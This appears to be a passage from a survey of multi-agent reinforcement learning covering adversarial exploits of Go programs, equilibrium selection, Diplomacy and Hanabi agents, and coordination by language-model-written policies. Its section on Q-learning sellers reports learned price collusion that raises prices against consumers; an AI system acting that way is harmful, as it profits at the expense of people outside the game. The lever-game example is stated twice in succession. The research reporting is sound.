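Self-play can in principle learn the correct value of every Go position, but in practice it trains mostly on positions that its own moves produce. If neither copy of the program plays towards a position it misjudges, the mistake doesn't lose training games, so it isn't corrected. Wang and colleagues add that self-play will already have removed the easily found weaknesses, so the remaining ones tend to be hard to find by ordinary play.

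KataGo's developer gave a similar explanation in the online discussion of *Beyond the Board*. Rings are rare in self-play, and what the network learns about ordinary capturing fights does not carry over to them well enough. There are also an enormous number of possible ring fights, which differ in features such as the size of the ring, the empty points around each group, and whether the group inside can survive. An adversary tends to find only one or two of these flaws, which helps explain why training on known attacks left the network open to so many others.

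The gift attack has a slightly different cause. The shape it uses comes up fairly often in normal games, where giving up the stones is harmless because the repetition rule doesn't apply. The developer found that changing the rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions. He suspects that the network generalized too broadly from the common case.

Because the transformer failed as well, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is probably a cause. In self-play, a program faces an opponent that is equally strong and chooses moves the same way, so it has little incentive to explore unusual positions. They have not tested this explanation by training a strong Go program another way.

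### What a failed attack proves

An adversary trained against a frozen policy gives only a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, as the challengers did in Littman's soccer test. If the adversary does well, the policy is exploitable, but a poor result may only mean that the adversary was badly trained.

In the Go experiments, defences worked against some adversaries but not others. The patched KataGo won all 1,000 games against the first adversary, then lost every game to the second when it played without search. After the nine rounds of defence, one new adversary stopped improving with a 4% win rate at 4,096 visits, while another won 42% of games even at 65,536.

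Researchers can make the bound tighter by training several challengers and reporting the best. Holeček and Lisý train ten PPO challengers that differ only in random seed. They also check whether each challenger earns at least as much as the frozen policy does against itself. One that earns less has not trained enough, because it could have matched that result by copying the policy. But ten runs of the same algorithm may all miss the same weakness. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three challengers with different methods, including PPO and a simple rule that looks one step ahead. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which trains no challenger and instead searches for a varied set of situations in which the agent plays badly.

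A win rate also means little unless we know how hard it was to achieve. Perfect play is out of reach in Go, so every program must have some weakness. Tseng and colleagues therefore judge a program partly by how much computing power an attacker needs to train a winning adversary. They also consider whether the program makes losing mistakes that a human would avoid, and all their defended programs did.

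### Street Fighter

Population methods might find such weaknesses during training, as the exploiters in AlphaStar's league were meant to. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest trying these methods in Go. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on a small scale in Street Fighter II, a video game in which two characters fight. The agents saw only the screen, and both players controlled the same character, Ryu.

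The researchers compared five training methods: independent PPO, in which both players learn at the same time; a two-speed version, in which they learn at different rates; fictitious self-play; PSRO; and a league modelled on AlphaStar's. They froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a new PPO player against it until that player stopped improving. Against an equilibrium strategy in this game, a challenger could win no more than half the time. The table gives separate figures for agents on the left and right sides of the screen.

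| Training method | Elo, left / right | Challenger's win rate, left / right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-speed PPO | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

On the left side, the league agent was rated 600 points above the independent PPO agent, so the Elo formula predicts it would win 97% of their games, but the two did about equally badly against a trained challenger. On the right side, the lowest-rated agent of all (919) lost to its challenger slightly less often than the league agent. The differences between methods are mostly within the margin of error. A policy trained only against the game's built-in opponent lost 99% of the time, so training against other learners may have helped a little.

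People could also exploit the agents, beating them fairly consistently by crouching defensively and kicking low at the right moment. Ding's doctoral dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reprints these results and still lists closing the gap as a problem for future research.

The league was tiny compared with AlphaStar's. Each side trained for about 650 million steps without human games to learn from, and the best right-side agent was rated below the built-in opponent. A larger league might be harder to exploit, but showing that would require the same test with new challengers.

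## What should an agent aim for beyond two-player zero-sum games?

Go programs are hard to make safe, but the goal is clear, because equilibrium play in a two-player zero-sum game is safe against any opponent. This guarantee does not hold when there are more players or when their interests partly agree, and no other goal is generally accepted.

### An equilibrium policy can lose

Suppose three players each show heads or tails. If one player's choice differs from the other two, each of those two pays that player one point. If all three match, nobody pays. When everyone chooses at random, each player averages 0 and nobody gains by changing strategy alone.

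Now suppose the second player always shows heads and the third always shows tails. The first player always matches one of them and pays 1 to the other, so every policy, including random play, loses 1 per round. The opponents may have formed a coalition, or they may be careless players who never vary their choice. Their pattern also forms an equilibrium with random play by the first player, because either opponent would go from gaining an average of 1/2 per round to losing 1/2 by switching. The same random policy therefore earns the first player 0 in one equilibrium and −1 in the other.

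A further problem arises when players compute different equilibria. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* gives the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players choose points on a ring and want to be as far from each other as possible. Every evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player takes its place in a different one, the players are unlikely to end up evenly spaced. Requiring the payoffs to sum to zero does not help when there are more than two players, because any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if one adds a dummy player who has no moves and whose payoff offsets the others' total gain or loss.

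Choosing among several equilibria is called the equilibrium selection problem. Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, distinguish two kinds of coordination. Players must first agree on which equilibrium to play. In a Nash equilibrium they can then act independently, but in a correlated equilibrium they also need a shared signal during play.

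### What a mediator adds in Chicken

The benefit of a signal depends on the payoffs. In this version of Chicken, the first number in each cell is the row driver's payoff:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Go straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the other driver swerves with probability $p$, swerving earns $3p+(1-p)=1+2p$ on average and going straight earns $4p$. The two are equal at $p=1/2$, so in the mixed Nash equilibrium each driver earns 2 on average, and they crash a quarter of the time.

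Suppose instead that a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver what to do. Each driver earns $(3+1+4)/3=8/3$ on average. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so obeying earns 4 and disobeying earns 3. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so obeying earns $(3+1)/2=2$ and disobeying earns $(4+0)/2=2$. Neither driver gains by disobeying.

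The mediator cannot recommend mutual swerving much more often. If it did so half the time and split the rest evenly between the two outcomes in which only one driver swerves, a driver told to swerve would expect the other to swerve with probability 2/3. That driver would then earn 8/3 by going straight and only 7/3 by obeying.

| Arrangement | Crash probability | Average payoff for each driver | Can a driver gain by deviating? |
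|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 1/4 | 2 | No |
| Mediator tosses a coin to decide who swerves | 0 | 2.5 | No |
| Mediator mixes the three safe outcomes equally | 0 | 2.67 | No |
| Both drivers always swerve | 0 | 3 | Yes |

### What no-regret learners reach

Garrido-Merchán shows that correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are the same in every game with two players and two actions each, including Chicken. In these games, committing to one action in advance changes what a player does only when the recommendation would have been the other action, so it has the same effect as disobeying that recommendation. With more actions, the two kinds of equilibrium can differ, and a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of actions that no sensible player would choose.

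Suppose two players each choose left or right, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Each choice also has a penalized version, which earns the player who uses it 0.1 less whatever the other does. If both players choose penalized left in half of the rounds and penalized right in the other half, each earns 0.9. A player who commits in advance to plain left matches only half of the time and earns 0.5, so the pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play penalized left would rather choose plain left and earn 1.

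Unlike ordinary regret, swap regret detects this mistake, because it compares a player's results with what the player would have earned by following rules such as "whenever I chose costly left, choose plain left instead". If every player's average swap regret goes to zero, joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Garrido-Merchán notes that a known construction turns any no-regret method into one whose average swap regret goes to zero.

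*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) constructs no-regret algorithms that converge to coarse correlated equilibria made up entirely of strictly dominated actions. These algorithms were specially designed, and many learners would avoid such actions. A mean-based learner, for instance, almost never chooses an action whose average past payoff is clearly below another's. In the example above, the payoff from plain left is always 0.1 higher than from costly left, so a mean-based learner soon drops costly left. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) proves that if two mean-based learners converge, they reach a coarse correlated equilibrium without dominated actions of this kind.

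Aiming for correlated equilibrium still leaves problems. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (2022) points out that an approximate correlated equilibrium may consist of actions that become dominated once the other players drop their own dominated actions. Ruling this out can require an exponentially small approximation error. Piliouras and colleagues also show that play can remain chaotic even when swap regret falls at the best possible rate.

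Markov games are more complicated because a player's actions also affect which states follow. A direct extension of coarse correlated equilibrium would be one fixed joint policy that no player wants to abandon before play begins, but computing one even approximately is PPAD-hard. In *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, D'Andrea and Light (2026) proved that two standard learners approach a weaker condition called Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium. One is a policy gradient method, and the other is an actor-critic method, which combines a policy with learned value estimates.

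The condition applies to all the joint policies that the learners pass through, taken together. Suppose someone draws one of these policies at random, and a player sees the current state but not which policy was drawn. The player may replace its current action with a fixed alternative, after which everyone follows the drawn policy. At equilibrium, no such replacement benefits the player on average.

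D'Andrea and Light use an investment game to show how much this weaker condition permits. Two players can pay to raise the chance of moving from a bad state to a good one, and each wants to invest in the bad state exactly when the other invests with probability below 1/2. There are three stationary equilibria. In two of them one player always invests and the other never does, and in the third both invest with probability 1/2. The weaker condition also allows the learners to spend half of their time with one player investing with probability 2/3 and the other never investing, and the other half with the roles reversed. Neither pair of policies is an equilibrium, and a training run can meet the condition without its policies ever settling.

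### Joint PSRO

Population methods can aim for correlated equilibria directly. In ordinary PSRO, each player draws one of its stored policies independently. Independent draws cannot reproduce the mediator's distribution in Chicken, because two drivers who each sometimes go straight will sometimes crash. Joint PSRO, by Marris and colleagues, instead solves the meta-game for a joint distribution over combinations of policies, one per player.

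To reach a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player then trains one best response to the others' mixture, ignoring the mediator's recommendation. To reach a correlated equilibrium, it trains a separate response for each policy the mediator might recommend, because the player learns something different from each recommendation about what the others will do. This can double a player's population in every round. Like ordinary PSRO, both versions provably reach their target equilibrium if the best responses are exact, although this may take exponential time.

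A meta-game usually has many correlated equilibria, so the solver also needs a selection rule. Marris and colleagues propose the equilibrium with the highest Gini impurity, $1-\sum_a\sigma(a)^2$, which spreads probability as evenly as the equilibrium conditions allow. This equilibrium is always unique and can be computed in polynomial time. In the version of Chicken above, however, it gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 1/4, which is the mixed Nash equilibrium and includes crashes. Maximising total payoff instead gives the mixture of three safe outcomes. A third rule, choosing the equilibrium whose recommendations players most strictly prefer to obey, gives the coin toss. The rules differ because an even spread makes the next best response robust against many opponents, whereas players want a high total payoff at the end.

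Marris and colleagues tested joint PSRO on small games. In three-player Kuhn poker, several solvers converged to a coarse correlated equilibrium within numerical accuracy. In Trade Comm, where two players with the same reward must find a compatible trade, exact coarse correlated solvers reached the best possible total reward and the traditional PSRO solvers did not. The method also found the best value in Sheriff, a negotiation between a smuggler and an official who may accept bribes. The experiments used exact best responses and payoffs, so they give little evidence about learned responses in large games. Bighashdel and colleagues note that in general-sum games a population may specialise in one equilibrium and leave most strategies unexplored. Some solvers reduce this risk by giving every stored policy a minimum probability during response training.

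### Who supplies the signal

During training, one program controls all the players and can draw their policies together. At play time, something outside the players must coordinate the draw by sending a signal, which Garrido-Merchán describes as a random seed that every agent reads. Joint PSRO needs this signal only once, before the game starts, but the mediator must know every player's payoffs to compute the distribution over joint policies, and the players must have agreed on that distribution. A traffic light avoids both problems because it is part of the junction, and drivers know what its colours mean.

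A correlated equilibrium depends on the shared signal. In the mediator's best distribution for Chicken, each driver swerves two times in three. If both keep this frequency but choose independently, they crash one time in nine and each earns 2.44 instead of 2.67. Independent play at this frequency is not an equilibrium either, because a driver who switches to always going straight earns 2.67. A coarse correlated equilibrium also requires players to commit in advance to obeying the signal. Agents from separate developers usually have no shared seed to provide such a signal, which is one reason they have difficulty with unfamiliar partners.

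### Six-player poker without a guarantee

Brown and Sandholm set these concepts aside for Pluribus (2019), a poker program intended to beat elite human players consistently at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Pluribus computed a blueprint strategy by counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) in self-play, which took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices. It then searched for a better policy during play.

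Solving to the end of a hand takes too much computation with more players, so the search stops early. It then lets each remaining player choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint and versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. A one-sided policy does badly against at least one of these, which pushes the search towards balanced play.

| Match | Hands | Pluribus's winnings, in thousandths of a big blind per hand | Standard error |
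|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of Pluribus and five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies of Pluribus and one professional | 10,000 | 32 | 15 |

Both results are statistically significant in one-sided tests (p = 0.028 and p = 0.014), but the margins of error are wide. In the second match, the professionals Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson played 5,000 hands each. Elias lost 40 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which was statistically significant, and Ferguson lost 25, which was not.

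CFR is not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium with six players. In every finite game, however, its average regret goes to zero, and it eliminates strictly dominated actions, including those that become dominated after others are gone. These weaker guarantees help to explain why the blueprint was sensible, but not why it beat professionals. Coalitions, the danger in the heads-and-tails game, were also hard to form in these matches, because the five professionals played under aliases without knowing who else was taking part, and the copies of Pluribus did not know who their opponents were. Success at poker under these conditions does not show that self-play is safe in games where opponents can cooperate.

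### Sellers who learn to keep prices high

In general-sum games, learners may also do well at the expense of people outside the game. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), simulated sellers set prices by Q-learning. In the main experiment, two sellers, each with a unit cost of 1, chose simultaneously from 15 prices based on both prices from the previous round. The competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price alone, was about 1.47. A monopolist would charge about 1.92.

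The sellers could not communicate and had no instructions to collude, yet they settled on prices well above the competitive level. On a scale where competitive profit is 0 and monopoly profit is 1, they averaged 0.70 to 0.90, depending on the learning settings. At one representative setting, the figure was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Play took about 850,000 rounds to stabilise at a typical setting.

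Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to punish price cuts. When they forced one seller to undercut for one round, its rival also cut its price, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Sellers that could not remember past prices, or cared little about future profit, priced close to the competitive level, as expected if high prices depend on the threat of retaliation. About half of the sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

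Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers and confirmed the high prices, which averaged 0.668 on a similar scale. They then froze the learned policies and tested the explanation.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one seller to cut its price for a round | Prices return to their earlier pattern in 1,006 of 1,024 pairs, and the cut is unprofitable in 946 |
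| Force one seller to raise its price for a round | The rival cuts its price below its usual level in 960 pairs |
| Find the most profitable long-term plan against the frozen rival | It earns 17.5% more on average |
| Face a rival that charges a high price until undercut, then prices competitively for good | 1,577 of 2,048 sellers undercut it within four rounds |
| Pair sellers from different training runs | The price index falls from 0.669 to 0.134 |

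The response to a price rise, which Epivent and Lambin had found earlier, does not look like a threat meant to deter undercutting. In 89% of pairs, play reached the same prices or cycle of prices from all 225 possible starting points, so it would return there after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in 92% of sessions and interpreted it as sellers restarting cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that prices stay high because the sellers stop exploring before they discover profitable deviations.

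The two studies still conflict over how close the sellers come to equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one pair in which both sellers played a best response. They believe the earlier check considered only one-step changes, although Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with best responses. Training time explains part of the gap. Five pairs trained until their policies were stable, as in the original experiment, left a profitable deviation of 10.4%, but five pairs are too few to be conclusive.

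High prices can also arise without any punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that short-sighted sellers reach competitive prices if they learn what the prices they did not choose would have earned. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) attributes the higher prices that arise without this information to statistical mistakes. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) also finds high prices when sellers estimate demand from a wrong model and choose the price that is best under that model.

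The effect also depends on the setting. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of available prices from 15 to 200 with the same amount of training, the price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reviews work in which collusive prices broke down against new opponents, or when exploration favoured low prices. However, collusion may be a greater concern with better learning algorithms. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), algorithms more advanced than Q-learning reached collusive prices much faster in some runs, with each seller playing a best response to the other.

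Evidence from real markets agrees with the simulations, though it cannot show the mechanism. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins in local duopolies rose after both firms adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Regulators could check whether a seller's prices leave it with high regret, but *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes a simulation in which such an audit missed collusion. Because the auditor did not know the sellers' true costs, their high prices looked like competitive prices for sellers with higher costs.

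## Why do self-play agents fail with unfamiliar partners and people?

Pricing programs that kept prices high with their training partners mostly lost that ability when paired with programs from other training runs. Agents have a similar problem in common-payoff games, where no player has a reason to exploit another and the difficulty is choosing the same solution as one's partner.

### The lever game

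*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they earn its payoff, and otherwise they earn nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9.

Consider a game in which two agents earn a reward only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers give a reward of 1, and a tenth gives 0.9. Self-play can settle on any of the nine, and because nothing in the game distinguishes them, each training run makes an arbitrary choice. Two separately trained agents therefore match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 every time if both chose the tenth lever, but self-play never chooses it because an agent paired with a copy of itself earns more with any of the others.

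Hu and colleagues call this problem zero-shot coordination. Designers may agree on a learning rule beforehand, but the agents it produces first meet when they play. The usual test is cross-play, in which researchers pair policies from separate training runs and compare their score with the score each policy gets when paired with a copy of itself.

### Training against relabelled copies

Their method, other-play, starts from the set $\Phi$ of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as any reordering of the nine equal levers. It looks for the policy that does best when the partner's half has been relabelled at random:

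$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\big]$$

Here $J$ is the shared return and $\phi(\pi_2)$ is the partner's policy after relabelling. An agent that always pulls the third lever now faces a partner who pulls one of the nine at random, and earns 1/9 on average. Relabelling does not affect the odd lever, so an agent that always pulls it earns 0.9.

In Hanabi, players cannot see their own cards. In one mismatched pair of ordinary self-play agents, one hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but the other understood "play your second card". Because the five colours are interchangeable, Other-play shuffles them separately for each player in every training game, which removes conventions tied to a particular colour.

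Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. With the other-play agent, they averaged 15.75 points out of 25 and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. These averages include points from lost games, which the usual rules score as zero.

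Other-play needs a designer who knows the game's symmetries. It also allows agents to form conventions that don't depend on any particular label. For example, one agent trained this way used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

### Off-belief learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, change how an agent interprets its partner's past moves. The agent assumes that a fixed policy $\pi_0$ chose every past move and that everyone will follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. The value of an action $a$ to a player who has observed $\tau$ is

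$$Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(a\mid\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim B_{\pi_0}(\tau)}\big[\,r+V^{\pi_1}(h')\,\big]$$

where $B_{\pi_0}(\tau)$ gives the probability of each full situation $h$ if $\pi_0$ made the past moves, and $h'$ is the situation that follows. If $\pi_0$ plays at random, a hint carries only its literal content. A card that the partner calls green is green, and the player infers nothing from the partner's decision to mention it.

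In a small example game, Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. She can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can then guess, which earns the pair 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or stop for half a point. Agents trained by self-play learn to use the light as a code for the pet, but about half of the training runs learn the opposite code, so pairs from different runs score either 10 or −10. With off-belief learning, Bob learns nothing from the light, so Alice gives up 5 points to show him the pet, and the pair scores 5 whichever runs the two agents come from.

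Hu and colleagues prove that for a given $\pi_0$ and a fixed amount of randomness in the policy, this procedure has only one solution when players take turns. This is because the beliefs do not depend on the policy being learned, so the value of each decision is determined once the later decisions are fixed. The guarantee does not hold for games with simultaneous moves unless the designer imposes an order on the moves.

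The procedure can also be repeated with $\pi_1$ as the new $\pi_0$. A level 2 agent expects its partner to hint at useful cards, as a level 1 agent would, and can draw conclusions from that. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. Clone Bot is a network trained to imitate people's online games.

| Method | With its own copy | With other training runs | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
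| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The self-play agents used a different network, so their row is only roughly comparable. Playing without conventions lowers the score by about 3 points at level 1, and the higher levels make up the loss. Sokota and colleagues obtained record Hanabi scores with Ataraxos, but it was playing with copies of itself, so the scores don't show how it would play with unfamiliar partners.

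### Cooking with people

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues tested agents with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, and deliver the soup for a joint reward of 20. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, trained a network to imitate them, and then used PPO to train an agent to cooperate with that network.

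Sixty people each played with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model earned significantly more on average than agents trained by self-play or in a population. It led in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of the other two methods in the rest. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited beside it while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play and population agents acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

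Carroll and colleagues explain why such rigidity does little harm in chess. An opponent's mistake can only help an agent that planned for the worst case, whereas a partner's mistake can ruin a plan that depends on it. In their example, an agent chooses a branch that gives a reward of 8 if its partner plays well and 1 otherwise.

The population agents had trained with one another, so they could share the same habits. A later method, fictitious co-play, trains a pool of policies separately and then trains an agent to cooperate with all of them. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a pool in which every policy makes onion soup because it takes fewer moves than tomato soup. An agent trained with these policies spoils the soup of a person who prefers tomatoes. The paper proposes adding partners with varied preferences, including preferences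 that lower the score.

*OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that the agents published by Carroll and colleagues, including the one trained with a human model, could fail even in the simplest kitchen. When a person left plates on several counters, agents stood in corners or repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion.

Researchers now vary the game as well as the partner. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that training with diverse partners often does not prepare an agent reliably for new ones. They block some states during training, which creates many virtual versions of the game and exposes the agent to many kinds of imperfect partner. The method outperformed its rivals on several benchmarks and worked well with people. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues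 (2026) train networks to infer a partner's location and habits from what the agent has seen, because the partner is sometimes out of view.

### Diplomacy without human data

Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, writing their orders secretly and revealing them at once. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order matches the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so allies must guess each other's orders. In an unfinished game, a player with $C_i$ centres scores $C_i^2/\sum_j C_j^2$, so an equal share among the seven players is 14.3%.

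In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA by self-play alone. At each position, DORA selects candidate orders, approximately solves the resulting small game, and trains its value network on the result, much as Nash-Q does. A double oracle step adds promising new orders, because a player often has more than $10^{20}$ to choose from.

In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA averaged 78% over 26 games against top human players after a correction for luck, though a challenger trained against it won 90.5% of its games. In the seven-player game, however, one DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program based on human games, while one SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs. Two DORAs that differed only in random seed scored 7.5% and 3.2% when each played alone against six copies of the other. Self-play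 had found different equilibria in different runs, none of them close to the way people play.

### A pull towards human play

The remedy was a pull towards a reference policy, like the one that stops self-play from cycling, except that here the reference comes from people. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced this method as piKL. They first train an anchor policy $\tau_i$ to imitate human games. Each player in the search then maximises

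$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i,\tau_i)$$

When the search converges, each action has a probability proportional to $\tau_i(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, where $Q(a)$ is its expected payoff. Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10%, although B has an expected payoff 0.2 higher. The policy plays B 12% of the time with $\lambda=1$, 45% with $\lambda=0.1$, and almost always with $\lambda=0.01$.

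Pulling search towards an imitation policy can make a model of people more accurate as well as stronger. People plan ahead, and imitation alone captures this poorly. In chess, a pure imitation policy predicted 53.2% of the moves of players rated about 1900, and adding search with a pull towards that policy raised the figure to 54.3%. In chess and Go, with some settings, the combined model won more than 90% of games against the imitation policy while still predicting human moves better.

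### Diplodocus and Cicero

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained Diplodocus by combining piKL with DORA's self-play. People vary in how closely they follow common habits, so the search draws each player's $\lambda$, which controls this closeness, from a range of values. Diplodocus itself plays with the lowest value in the range, so it plans for fairly human behaviour from others while its own policy is nearly unrestricted.

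Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was present but not which player it was. The table ranks the 43 participants who played at least five games by Elo. The two versions of Diplodocus differ in how strongly training pulled them toward human play.

| Player | Games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
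| Highest-ranked person | 13 | 25% ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| Best response to the imitation policy | 50 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The margins are one standard error, so the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people or than an agent that simply exploits an imitation policy. Diplodocus did clearly outperform DORA.

Cicero (2022) extended the approach to ordinary Diplomacy, where players negotiate in private messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how Cicero predicts the other players' moves from the board and the conversation, plans its own move, and passes the plan to a language model that writes messages consistent with it. Filters then discard messages that are nonsensical or strategically harmful. The self-play that trained the planning module penalised moves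 too far from human play, and the language model learned from 40,408 human games with dialogue.

Cicero, built by Meta, played 40 games anonymously in an online league, against 82 people by Meta's count. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) tested it in 24 more games with 69 human players. Cicero finished with more supply centres on average, but players who knew a program was present could identify it reliably, though not perfectly. The study casts doubt on whether its communication is as strong as its tactics, so its league results are weaker evidence of skill at negotiation than of skill at the game.

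### Does staying close to people cost strength?

A policy that stays close to human play may inherit human mistakes. This is a good reason to avoid human data in two-player zero-sum games, where Ataraxos in Stratego and the two-player version of DORA both beat top players without using human data.

In seven-player Diplomacy, however, the pull toward human play increased strength. Among a mixed group of programs, the two versions of Diplodocus, which trained with the pull, scored 29% and 28%. A program with the same network design that started from human play but trained without the pull scored 15%. Starting from human data was not enough, because the program's moves drifted away from human ones during training and it scored far lower against human-like opponents.

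The pull toward human play also has little effect when Diplodocus chooses its own moves, and matters mainly for predicting what others will do. After the opening turn, Diplodocus plays with $\lambda=0.0001$. Even an order that people choose once in a million times incurs a penalty of only $0.0001\times\ln(10^6)\approx0.0014$, compared with an average score of 0.143.

An agent's strength in such games still depends on who else is playing. A program that Bakhtin and colleagues trained starting from human play scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but 3.2% against six DORAs. So an agent designed to play with people could do badly among agents that learned entirely from self-play.

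### Policies written by language models

By late 2026, general-purpose language models had overtaken specialised methods on several coordination benchmarks. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write a policy as a program that would work with unknown partners. Each model had two hours to test and revise its program, using only games between copies of that program. The finished program then ran without the model. The table averages their published results over the six kitchens of Overcooked V2, a harder version of the cooking game. Scores can be negative.

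| Method | With its own copy | With other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-play | 142 | 15 |
| Fictitious co-play | 58 | 16 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Separate runs of one model share everything it learned in training, which may include the benchmark itself. But GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, and programs written by models from different companies also cooperated well, including in two newly designed kitchens. The models may still rely on common knowledge of how such tasks usually go, as people do when they cooperate with strangers.

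In Hanabi the programs were weaker than neural networks, probably because it is hard to write rules for tracking beliefs over a long game, but they were better at following instructions. Chirra and colleagues gave the models a written description of conventions that human players use, then trained a neural network by self-play with a penalty for departing from the resulting program's moves. The penalty again pulls the network towards a human-compatible policy, but the human knowledge comes from text instead of recorded games. The table includes as test partners both bots trained on more than 147,000 human games and Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows the written conventions.

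| Method | Own copy | Other runs | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a strong entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Fable, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network pulled towards Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The first row shows why agreement between training runs is not a sufficient test. PPO with a strong entropy bonus cooperates almost perfectly with other runs of itself, but scores less than half as much with the bots trained on human games. Pulling the same method towards the program lowers its score with its own copy by 0.2 points and raises its score with those bots by 10. The gain may not carry over fully to people, because all the partners in these tests were programs.

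## Is any learning rule guaranteed to find an equilibrium?

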